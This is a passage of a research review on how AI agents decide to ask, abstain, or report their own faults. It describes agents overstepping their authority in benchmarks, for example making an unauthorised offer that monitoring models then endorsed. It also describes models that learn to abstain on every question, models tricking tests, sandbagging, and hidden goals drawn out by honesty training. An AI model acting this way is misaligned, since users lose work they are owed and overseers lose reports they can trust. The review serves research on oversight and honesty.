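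Across 11 models, agents passed 92.8% of the checks that were hard for technical reasons and 69.7% of those that were hard for organisational reasons. They passed 74.9% of the checks on acting within their authority and leaving other people's decisions to those people. These checks don't isolate help requests as HiL-Bench does, because an agent can pass some of them by waiting or saying nothing. But they can detect when an agent notifies four colleagues and fails to ask the fifth, whose approval it needs.

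At its highest effort, Astra solved 84% of the tasks at least once in three runs but only 50% in all three. In half of the tasks it solved inconsistently, it did something it was not supposed to do in a failed run. Other scores based on the best of three attempts, including those on the HiL-Bench leaderboard, may also overstate how reliably a model succeeds.

Barres and colleagues also ran nine of the models at two levels of reasoning effort. More reasoning led to 30% fewer failures to do something required, but only 10% fewer failures to hold back. In AbstentionBench, by contrast, more reasoning generally made models worse at holding back.

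A second model does not reliably catch this kind of mistake. The researchers gave five models records of the workdays, without the checks, and asked them to judge whether the agent had handled the days well. Four of the five objected to fewer than 40% of the failed runs. The models approved the two days with the unauthorised offer in all 30 readings, and in 19 of these they described the offer and endorsed it. One reasoned that the director had the authority to schedule the slot, and the agent had presumably made the same mistake.

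People find this difficult too. Professionals worked through the same days, some with an AI assistant, and the researchers compared their results with the agents' on 27 tasks. The average agent did far better than the professionals on technical checks, but on discretion and fairness it led by only one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The professionals were new to the company and their clock ran at eight times normal speed, so experienced staff would probably do better.

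The failure rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work. The benchmark includes only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, and the simulated colleagues may be more patient than real ones.

### Failures that nobody planted

In HiL-Bench, someone has identified every gap in advance and written down the answer. When a system degrades, there may be nobody who already knows what is wrong. Suppose a fault causes an agent's database tool to return last year's records, and the agent asks whether something has gone wrong with it. In a company, this question might be very valuable. In HiL-Bench, the agent would receive the reply "irrelevant question" and its precision would fall, because the fault is not one of the listed gaps.

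CoworkerBench also fixes its checks in advance, and Barres and colleagues discard any run in which the scripted events don't happen as written. This makes the scores fair, but it excludes many accidents that a deployed agent must handle.

The tests also change the task but leave the agent intact. An agent can use all its normal abilities to notice a missing definition, whereas the Claude Code bug erased the agent's record of its reasoning. Neither benchmark removes part of an agent's memory partway through a task to see whether it reports the loss. They also cannot detect a decline over months, because each task starts afresh.

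Even for ordinary gaps, HiL-Bench leaves out the hardest decisions about when to ask. It excludes gaps that an agent could guess, so asking about a planted gap is always correct. A claims agent more often faces a smudged digit that it has an 85% or 95% chance of reading correctly. Whether it should ask then depends on how much harm a misreading would do and how much of a person's time asking would take.

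Every HiL-Bench task contains at least three gaps, and the instructions encourage questions. The results therefore provide little evidence about how an agent would perform if it met only one real problem in 500 routine claims. At that frequency, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 25 needless flags for each real problem.

Researchers could test something closer to real degradation by introducing faults into only some runs, without telling the agent. They might feed it outdated records or delete part of its history, then compare how often it raises a flag in the damaged and undamaged runs. This would give both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, but only for the faults that researchers had thought of.

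## What training experiments show about teaching models to abstain and ask

Many of the models in these tests guessed when they should have declined or asked, probably in part because their training had rewarded guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. The researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

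Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. To produce only true birthdays, a model would have to tell true ones from false ones, and they prove that its rate of false statements is roughly at least twice its error rate on that simpler task. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

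Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but most of the benchmarks developers compete on give no credit for this. If two models have the same knowledge, one that always guesses will rank higher than one that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks award points, and argue that adding a few hallucination tests won't be enough. Developers can evidently resist this incentive to guess to some extent, since Gemini 4 Argon rarely guessed in AA-Omniscience.

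### The three-way reward

The obvious remedy is to make a wrong answer worse than no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L*. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L* = (1 + *L*) × *p* − *L*

This is better than the 0 for abstaining when

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

With *L* = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with *L* = 9 the threshold rises to 90%. This is Chow's rule written as a reward. The claims agent that should ask whenever its chance of error exceeds 7% would need an *L* of about 13. With *L* = 0 the threshold is zero, so the model should answer however unsure it is, as in the exam that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

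Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained two small models with *L* = 1. Like most of the experiments below, theirs used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each question several times. Each attempt then gets a score relative to the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

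Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group consists of one wrong answer and one "I don't know". If everything except a right answer earns −1, both attempts have an advantage of zero, so training favors neither. With the three-way reward, the wrong answer earns −1 and the abstention 0, so their advantages are −1 and +1.

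The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to help it answer.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Imitating correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| Imitating correct answers, or "I don't know" where the model had never been right | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
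| Reinforcement learning, three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-way reward halved the number of wrong answers but also reduced right answers by about four per hundred questions. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time on a harder subset that almost no method could answer. But it was still wrong on about a quarter of the CRAG questions it answered, which would be far too many for an agent that pays claims.

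Wei and colleagues also tried different rewards for abstaining. With *L* = 1 and an abstention reward of *a*, the threshold is (1 + *a*)/2, so rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The abstention rates for these rewards were 15%, 24% and 34%. They conclude that 0 works best, but they measured success as right answers minus wrong ones, which is what a reward of 0 trains the model to maximize. If each abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with 0.5 would score 51.6 and the model trained with 0 would score 49.2. The best reward depends on how bad an error and an abstention each are for the user.

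### Learning to abstain from everything

TruthRL's reward can also teach a model to stop answering altogether. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. When they used the reward to train models on NaturalQuestions, a collection of questions from web searches, abstention rose rapidly early in training while accuracy fell, and the models often ended up abstaining on every question.

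This happens because, at the start of training, most groups of attempts that included an abstention had no right answers. If six of eight attempts are wrong and two are abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has one of −0.58. The model therefore abstains more often, including on questions it might have learned to answer. Once all eight attempts are abstentions, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and learning stops.

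Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain mathematically why a model can learn to abstain even on questions it usually answers correctly. All its decisions depend on shared parameters, so training on one question can affect what it does on others. Suppose the model is 90% likely to be right on half of the questions and 20% likely on the rest, and *L*, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 4.5. Answering earns 0.45 on average on the easy questions and loses 3.4 on the hard ones. Training therefore pushes the model to abstain on hard questions much more strongly than it pushes the model to answer easy ones, and some of the push to abstain carries over to the easy questions.

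Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should pull the model back. Che and colleagues show that this pull weakens along with the reward signal. Both contain the factor *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, with the remaining loss shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/*t* after *t* units of training, so the reward improves steadily even as the model answers less and less.

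Researchers tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 500 questions it answered well. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer one of them fell from almost 1 to below 0.01 in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model continued to answer the easy ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps, but it recovered after more than 6,000. The researchers ran the larger model only once, and they deliberately chose a mixture of questions for which answering everything would be a losing strategy.

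The collapse they describe happens only if that last condition holds and the model's average accuracy is below the threshold that the reward sets. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* provides a rough check. In it, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams and varied the reward for abstaining. Before training, and without the option to abstain, the 2-billion-parameter model was right on 47% of questions and the 4-billion-parameter model on 68%.

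| Reward for abstaining | Threshold it implies | 2B model abstained | 4B model abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The smaller model's abstention rate jumped as soon as the threshold passed the model's average accuracy of 47%. The larger model never collapsed, and the threshold never exceeded its average accuracy. The test set had only about 100 questions, but the pattern fits Che and colleagues' condition.

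The condition may also explain why TruthRL succeeded with a reward that failed in the KARL experiments. Before training, Llama gave slightly more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG with retrieved documents, but on NaturalQuestions it answered 39% correctly and 55% incorrectly. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL's data may not have met the condition. They also note that most frontier models had negative scores when AA-Omniscience launched, so developers could encounter this problem with much larger models.

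### Two repairs

Gao and colleagues make the reward depend on whether the model appears able to answer the question. If at least one attempt in a group of attempts at the same question is right, right answers earn 1, and wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If no attempt is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers −1. In the first stage of training, some questions instead use a plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. On those questions, a group without a right answer doesn't push the model to abstain, which gives it time to improve its answers. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward.

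On NaturalQuestions, Llama was right on 42.7% of questions and wrong on 16.7% after training with KARL. With TruthRL's reward, it was right on 34.9% and wrong on 11.5%. In this comparison, the model trained with TruthRL's reward abstained on 54% of questions rather than collapsing totally. KARL therefore produced 7.8 more right answers per hundred questions, but also 5.2 more wrong ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

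The extra errors are unsurprising because KARL sets a lenient standard for knowing something. If the model is right on only 20% of attempts, there is a 79% chance that at least one of seven attempts will be right, and an eighth attempt that abstains will then be penalised. If the other seven attempts all give answers, the reward favours answering once the model's chance of being right exceeds about 20%, compared with 50% for TruthRL. Gao and colleagues avoid the trap by setting a standard that is too lenient for an insurer to accept for payments.

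Che and colleagues would remove abstention from training altogether. Their model must answer every question and report a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. It then earns

*α* × *Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²

where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term, known as the *Brier score*, is smallest on average when *c* equals the true probability of being right. After training, developers choose a threshold and withhold any answer whose confidence is below it. An insurer could then raise the threshold for large payments without retraining the model.

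The weight *α* on correctness has to be greater than 1. Without a reward for being right, a model with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly could earn 0.79 on average by trying and reporting a confidence of 0.3, but it could earn 1 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. With *α* = 2, trying to answer correctly earns 1.39 on average, while the deliberate error still earns 1.

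*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) had earlier also combined a reward for correctness with a Brier score, and proved that the best policy under such a reward is both accurate and well calibrated. In Che and colleagues' experiment, coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%, on the same mixture of questions that had previously made the model stop answering. However, they used a small added component to read the confidence from the model's internal activations, and did not test whether a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

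### Does a dynamic reward move the threshold?

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varies the reward for abstaining according to how often the model's other attempts at the same question succeed, instead of using a fixed reward for every question. Let *p* be the share of answered attempts that are right. TIAR adds 1 − 2*p* to the advantage of every abstention in the group. For example, if one attempt is right, four are wrong and three are abstentions, *p* is 20% and each abstention gains 0.6. If four are right and one is wrong, each abstention loses 0.6.

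TIAR's adjustment is zero at *p* = 50%, which is already the threshold under TruthRL's reward. It makes abstaining more attractive below 50%, where abstaining was already the better choice, and less attractive above 50%, where it was already the worse one. At *p* = 30%, answering is worth −0.4 and abstaining 0. If abstaining instead earns 0.4, the gap doubles to 0.8 but the decision stays the same. TIAR therefore strengthens the signal on either side of the threshold without moving it. A company that needs 90% certainty would still have to change the penalty for errors.

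The measured benefit was small. TIAR had a better abstention score than TruthRL's reward on 17 of the 31 parts of AbstentionBench, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good more than a third of the time. Pan and colleagues trained each version only once. When they reduced the adjustment to 30% of its normal strength, performance collapsed, which suggests that the training was unstable. TIAR also makes no adjustment when every attempt in a group is an abstention, so it can't correct a model that has already stopped answering.

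### When the penalty disappears

Raising *L* should move the threshold, but GRPO can cancel the change because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose seven of eight attempts are abstentions and one is a wrong answer. With *L* = 1, the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65. With *L* = 9, its reward is nine times further below the others, but the standard deviation is also nine times larger, so the advantage is unchanged. A right answer in its place would have an advantage of +2.65. The model therefore learns to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, regardless of *L*, so a developer who wanted 90% certainty would be training it to answer at 60%. Che and colleagues show that this happens whenever answers have become rare.

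He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found the same fault while trying to build a model with an adjustable threshold. The user states a target in the prompt, such as 0.9, and the model should answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. In training, the penalty for an error is *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*) for a target of *t*, which makes the threshold equal to the target. In an earlier attempt by other researchers, the model behaved almost identically whatever the target. The team reproduced this failure and found that most groups contained only one or two different rewards. In a group with two, dividing by the standard deviation removes all information about the size of the penalty.

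The researchers stopped dividing by the standard deviation, but then a few errors at high targets could dominate the training, since an error at a target of 0.99 earns a reward of −99. They therefore shrink all the rewards for high targets. For example, dividing the rewards for a target of 0.9 by ten changes them from 1 and −9 to 0.1 and −0.9, and the threshold stays at 90%. Training starts with the full-sized rewards, so the model learns to distinguish between targets, and gradually moves to the smaller ones, which are more stable.

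Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 made the resulting 4-billion-parameter model abstain on 49% of questions instead of 19%, and raised its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. The target in the prompt is a useful control but not a guarantee, since 81% is well short of the 90% the user asked for. A company would have to measure the real accuracy at each setting. The targets used in training also went no higher than 0.9, below the 93% that the claims agent needs.

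He and colleagues trained abstention directly and avoided collapse, although Che and colleagues warn against training it directly. A likely reason is that the range of targets included low ones, at which answering almost everything earns a positive reward. This may have kept the model answering.

### Agents that search before they answer

An agent with a search tool has another reason to abstain too soon, because refusing takes one step and finding an answer takes many. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained agents to answer questions that require several facts from Wikipedia. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0, and a refusal a fixed amount in between. With a refusal reward of 0.05, an agent should answer if it has more than a 5% chance of being right. But an agent that started with no practice at searching learned to refuse 99.9% of questions, though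 it had reached 49% accuracy when trained with no reward for refusing.

Teaching the agent to search first, using 5,000 examples from a stronger model, prevented this collapse, but other methods still gave unpredictable results. When the researchers made 30% of the training questions unanswerable but did not explicitly reward refusal, the agent without this initial training refused 52% of test questions, while the agent with it refused only 2%.

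Their own method sets a different refusal reward for each question. They use an earlier version of the agent to estimate the probability *p* of a right answer, and the refusal reward starts at 1 − *p*^*γ*. The "courage" factor *γ* is between 0 and 1, and a lower value encourages the agent to keep searching. At *γ* = 1, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing if *p* is above 50%. At *γ* = 0.2, which worked best, the threshold is about 25%. The system also lowers the refusal reward when the agent refuses more questions in a batch than expected, and raises it when the agent refuses fewer.

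After this training, the agent that had first learned to search refused 19% of questions. It was right on 66% of those it answered, up from 56%, while its overall accuracy fell only from 55% to 53%. A fixed refusal reward of 0.2 gave similar accuracy on answered questions (65%) but lower overall accuracy (49%). Zhang and colleagues warn that their method may lead to more refusals on subjects that models know less about, such as minority cultures. The method also bases the agent's willingness to refuse on how well an earlier version performed, and that estimate will be out of date if the agent later gets worse.

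### Rewarding useful questions

An agent that abstains leaves the task undone, but one that asks the right question can finish it. In HiL-Bench, where agents must ask a simulated human about gaps in their instructions, Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the questions. Ask-F1, the benchmark's combined measure of question quality, gives a result only after the task is over, so they replaced it with a reward that the agent can earn as it works:

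- +0.3 for each question that targets an unresolved gap
- −0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats one already resolved
- at the end, the share of all the gaps that the agent found

Suppose a task has four gaps, and the agent asks five questions. Three resolve different gaps, one is irrelevant, and one repeats an earlier question. The agent earns 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4 = 1.45. Finding all four gaps without a wasted question would earn 2.2, and asking nothing would earn 0. An agent that asked 50 questions to find four of five gaps would earn −2.6, so asking far too many questions can score worse than asking none.

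The reward encourages an agent to ask when in doubt. In a task with four gaps, each successful question adds 0.55, including its contribution to the final share, and each useless one subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward if the question has more than about a 15% chance of finding a gap. That threshold suits a programmer who can answer in seconds, but a busy claims handler might want a much higher penalty for useless questions.

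Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, separately on 120 database tasks and 120 programming tasks, then tested it on 30 new tasks of each kind. In both cases, more of its questions were on target, it found more of the gaps, and it solved more of the tasks. Training did not reward solving the task, so the higher success rate is good evidence that the questions were useful. With only 30 test tasks of each kind, though, the margin of error on a success rate can be as large as 18 percentage points.

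The model trained on database tasks also asked better questions in programming tasks, and vice versa, although these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve alone. But every task in both sets had at least three gaps, and the agent used the same tool to ask the same kind of simulated human, so the model may partly have learned something simpler, that tasks of this sort always have something missing. Researchers could test this by giving the trained model complete instructions and counting the needless questions it asks.

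### From training tasks to real faults

The evidence on how far these skills transfer is mixed. After KARL training on general questions, Llama gave wrong answers to 9.5% of biomedical questions, down from 43.9%, with no loss of accuracy. Wei and colleagues report that TruthRL generalised from factual questions to school mathematics, where errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, but much of that improvement came from more right answers. When the TruthRL model didn't answer correctly, it had abstained 55% of the time in CRAG and only 18% of the time in mathematics. The model trained to imitate "I don't know" responses abstained too often instead, refusing 91% of the mathematics problems.

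Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict the result from HiL-Bench, because Lindsey is judging much larger models and a wider range of behaviour. Moving from databases to programming with the same tool for asking questions is a much smaller change than moving to a task where an agent has to notice that its own memory is failing.

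The design of the reward is a reason to doubt that the skill would extend to real degradation. A penalty for errors can teach a model the right threshold, but the model must still estimate its chance of being right, and it learned to do this while everything was working. Suppose the claims agent has learned that it reads 97% of typed forms correctly, and then a software update makes the scanner drop the last digit of every amount. The forms still look clear, so the agent's estimate stays at 97%, above the 93% threshold, and it pays the wrong amount on every claim. A higher penalty in training would have helped only if it had stopped the agent from handling such forms altogether.

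An agent is more likely to flag a fault that leaves a trace it can notice, such as a total that doesn't match the items on the form. Developers could plant faults in only some runs and use them for training as well as testing, rewarding flags in the damaged runs and penalising them in the undamaged ones. This would teach the agent to flag a fault before it acts, whereas confession training rewards an honest account afterwards.

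Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows sometimes. When Jha and colleagues trained their smaller model on open-ended mathematics with an abstention reward of −0.25, it never abstained, because it had almost never said "I don't know" before. It began to abstain only after they trained it on examples of abstention. An agent that has never questioned its own records would probably need examples of doing so too. The mix of damaged and undamaged practice runs would also matter, since an agent that meets a fault in every run may learn to expect one everywhere. To find out whether the agent had learned to notice degradation in general, developers would have to test it on kinds of fault absent from its training. For example, they could train it with missing records and misread digits, then test whether it reports that part of its own history has been erased.

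## How far a model's report about itself can be believed

Training can make an agent more likely to flag a problem, but the flag also has to be accurate. A *self-report* is a model's own statement about what it did, what it knows or how well it performed. Suppose the insurer asks its claims agent every evening whether anything went wrong that day. On Monday the scanner drops the last digit of every amount, and the agent reports no problems because it hasn't detected the error. On Tuesday it can't open a form, invents an amount, and reports that it read the amount on the form. On Wednesday everything works, but the agent reports several possible misreadings because its training rewarded it for admitting faults.

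Honesty training could correct the false report about the invented amount. But the agent couldn't learn about the scanner from that training, and it might more often report misreadings that didn't happen.

### Confession training

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking, then one of the company's leading models, to report its own failings. After the model answers a user, a separate message asks it for a *confession*. This report lists every instruction and goal the answer should have met, states whether it met each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A judge model scores how complete and accurate the confession is. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps the reward for cheating and receives another for the admission.

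*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that admitting the truth to this judge is usually easier than fooling it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of writing a program that properly passes a set of tests, and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Cheating then gets more reward on average. If the model later denies cheating, it might also fool the judge half the time. But it can show exactly how it tricked the tests, and if the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, admitting gets more reward than denying. The judge's task is also easier, since it only has to check the fault the model has pointed out instead of searching the whole answer for one.

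OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, for example alternating between 12 and 18, and the same judge graded both the texts and the confessions. The model learned to print the required number after a sentence whatever its real length. For example, one letter opens with an 11-word sentence labelled "(12)". As training went on, the judge missed more of the violations in the texts, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its violations.

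This is the best evidence that confessions can stay honest while the main answers get worse. But the researchers did not repeat the training without the confession reward, so we can't tell how much of the improvement that reward caused.

In tests designed to provoke cheating, hallucination and disobedience, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this headline figure as a share of all cases, not of violations, so the share of violations the model failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of the cases, and 44% if it broke them in only a tenth.

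Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state that it had failed an objective, where before it had often said it was unsure. The result got worse on one test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures to confess, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it did this to stay below the limit. A claims agent that confessed in this way would tell the insurer which payments to recheck but not why they were wrong, so the cause might go uncorrected.

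### Faults the model hasn't noticed

OpenAI found that when models failed to confess, it was almost always because they were confused by ambiguous instructions or didn't realise they had made a mistake. This is reassuring about lying but not about degradation, which is usually unintended. An agent with a faulty scanner may also not realise that anything is wrong, and so fail to report it.

The incentive to confess can't help such an agent. A model that tricked a test can explain how it did so and produce the evidence, but the claims agent has no evidence of a fault and would honestly report that it followed its instructions. The judge may reach the same conclusion if it sees the same damaged scans. Suppose the agent makes 100 wrong payments in a week, 20 because it guessed at amounts it couldn't read and 80 because of the scanner. If it confesses to 95% of the guesses and none of the scanner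 errors, it will report only 19 of the 100.

A confession's fixed format also limits what it can reveal. Barak and colleagues warn that a model might answer the report's questions honestly and still not mention a problem the questions don't cover. They think a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, is more likely to reveal such problems. They also tested a monitoring program that read confessions either in place of the chain of thought or alongside it. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some. Several of these tests measured whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, which a confession isn't designed to report.

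It is also unclear whether confession training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it, and the company's researchers found no deliberate omissions in its confessions before or after training, so there may have been few lies to correct. The training may have made the model more thorough, or just more likely to admit things. The researchers noted that the judge used in training tended to score longer confessions higher, and that on certain tests the trained model also reported misbehaviour slightly more often when none had occurred. But the model can't merely have learned what that judge rewarded, because a different judge with different instructions graded the tests.

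Making an agent more thorough may do more to reveal its degradation than making it more honest, because an honest agent that never checks its totals won't notice a missing digit.

### From wrong answers to hidden goals

A clearer test of honesty needs a model that would otherwise lie. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions. In the training examples, the model answered each question once correctly and once falsely. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly. None of these 770 short exchanges mentioned secret goals.

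The researchers then gave the model long tasks with instructions that included a hidden goal and told it to keep that goal confidential. One agent had to book flights for visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, though its flights cost far more. Another planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. The other two agents were tutors. One tried to get the user's email address, and the other tried to send a suspicious link. The model also did each task without a hidden goal for comparison.

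Afterwards, the researchers asked the model to choose between a statement that it had hidden goals and one that it didn't. They scored the answers with F1, the combination of precision and recall that HiL-Bench also uses to score questions. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal and scored 0. After training, the model scored 0.98 on average and falsely admitted to a hidden goal in at most 1% of the runs without one.

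The model's answers revealed less about what the goal was. Li and colleagues divided each goal into three details and counted a detail as found if it appeared in at least five of ten interrogations. The trained model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the original model revealed none. Giving the model an innocent cover story to use under questioning changed the result on only one of the four tasks.

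These results show that training on simple admissions can make a model more honest in very different situations, but further experiments show why this may not extend to degradation. The researchers built a second training set from difficult questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. When the model was trained to say that this answer was false, which was correct but contradicted what it believed, most of the wider gain in honesty disappeared. When it was trained to say that the answer was true, much of the gain returned. The training therefore seems to teach a model to report what it believes. If the claims agent believes that a repair costing 1,840 cost 184, an honest report will repeat the error.

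The model could also find its hidden goals by reading its instructions, whereas a gap in an agent's memory leaves no text to read. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be unable to describe a goal it learned in training. A fault introduced by a software update could be at least as hard to describe. The admissions also concerned what the model had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded, but the insurer needs to know what its agent actually did.

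The trained model also followed the developer's instructions less often when a user's request conflicted with them (61% of the time, compared with 72% for the original model). The developer had instructed the model to keep the goal secret, so part of its apparent honesty may be disobedience, although Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause.

An insurer could avoid this side effect by leaving the agent unchanged and training a separate copy to answer questions about the agent's records. In the experiments, the separate copy was slightly worse at detecting hidden goals than a model trained to report on itself, and considerably worse at describing them, but still far better than the original model. Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may report better on its own work because it can draw on reasoning it never wrote down, but they had not yet tested how much difference that makes.

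Whether training makes a model's reports about itself more honest seems to depend on what the model would have said without it. When Li and colleagues trained the model only on honest admissions, and not on the false answers that came before them, it revealed no details of its hidden goals on any task. The model had already been honest about such answers, so there was little to correct. In related experiments at Anthropic, training on honest self-reports raised the average rate of honesty from 27% to 52% in five unfamiliar settings, three of which used models deliberately trained to lie.

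The Anthropic researchers also tried to create a separate section of the output that would stay honest even when the model lied elsewhere. None of their attempts did better than training the model to be more honest in general and adding the section afterwards. OpenAI's word-count experiment gives some hope that such a section could work, but nobody has clearly shown that one will stay honest when the model has a strong reason to lie.

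### Should an agent yield to its own doubts?

An agent's report about itself may also conflict with its conclusions. The claims agent may conclude that a repair cost 1,840 and also judge that its reading of the form was unreliable. Philosophers use the term *epistemic akrasia* for believing something while also believing that the evidence doesn't justify it. The obvious remedy is a *veto*, a rule that withdraws every conclusion the agent judges unjustified.

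In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) argues against letting an agent's doubts veto its conclusions. The best case for the veto, according to Agolli, is that an agent usually can't tell which of its doubts are mistaken, so if most of them are right, it will do better by obeying them all than by ignoring them all. Agolli replies that this argument fails if the process that keeps or drops a conclusion has information that the self-assessment lacks. For example, Orgad and colleagues found that a probe of one model's internal states could separate its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for the model's own verdict on its answers.

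Agolli illustrates the argument with 1,000 conclusions that a reliable evaluator has criticised, 900 of which rest on unsound reasoning. An internal signal that the self-assessment can't consult is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the unsound ones.

| Internal signal | Self-assessment | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 |
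| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

Keeping a sound conclusion earns 1 point, keeping an unsound one loses 1, and dropping a conclusion earns nothing. An agent that follows its signal keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 unsound ones, for a score of 50. If its self-assessment can veto the signal, it keeps only the 39 conclusions in the first row and scores 37. The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but the veto changes the outcome only in the 101 cases where the signal is present and the self-assessment disagrees. The self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those. A good overall record therefore doesn't show that a self-assessment should be able to override the signal.

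The arithmetic is correct, but small changes to the assumptions reverse the result. The 101 disputed conclusions are worth keeping only if an unsound one does less than about 1.3 times as much harm as a sound one does good (57/44). At the insurer's prices, paying a sound claim without review saves 7 compared with sending it to the handler, while paying an unsound one loses 93, so the veto is clearly better for payments.

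The example also assumes an unusually good signal. Its *d′*, the measure of discrimination used earlier, is 3.3, whereas a signal with an AUROC of 0.85 has a *d′* of about 1.5 if its scores follow bell curves. With the best threshold, an agent using this weaker signal would keep about 22 sound conclusions and 12 unsound ones and score about 11, while an agent that ignored the signal and kept whatever its self-assessment approved would score 20. Agolli acknowledges that no study has yet measured a signal of sound reasoning, as opposed to correct answers, or shown that any current system meets the argument's conditions.

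The signal is even less trustworthy in a degraded system, because the fault may affect the signal as well. If a fault made the signal appear in more than about 11% of unsound cases instead of 5%, an agent that followed the signal would do worse than one that dropped every criticised conclusion.

Agolli's positive proposal holds up better against these objections than the case against the veto does. A negative self-assessment should trigger a check, even if it doesn't settle what the agent should believe. Suppose each check deducts 0.2 points and always reveals whether the reasoning was sound. Reporting all 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would score 13 points, and checking them first would score 36.8. Agolli adds that a self-assessment can count for more in deciding what an agent does than in deciding what it believes. The claims agent may still believe that the repair cost 1,840, but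 it should hold the payment and ask the handler.

Developers should also avoid rewarding an agent just because its self-assessments agree with its conclusions. The agent could earn that reward by approving everything it concludes, and people could no longer use its doubts to decide which cases to check. Africa and Ting, whose work Agolli cites, found that models gave themselves higher grades when those grades determined their rewards, but their accuracy did not rise to match. Confession training avoids this incentive because admitting a fault never reduces the reward for the answer.

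### Checking reports against known facts

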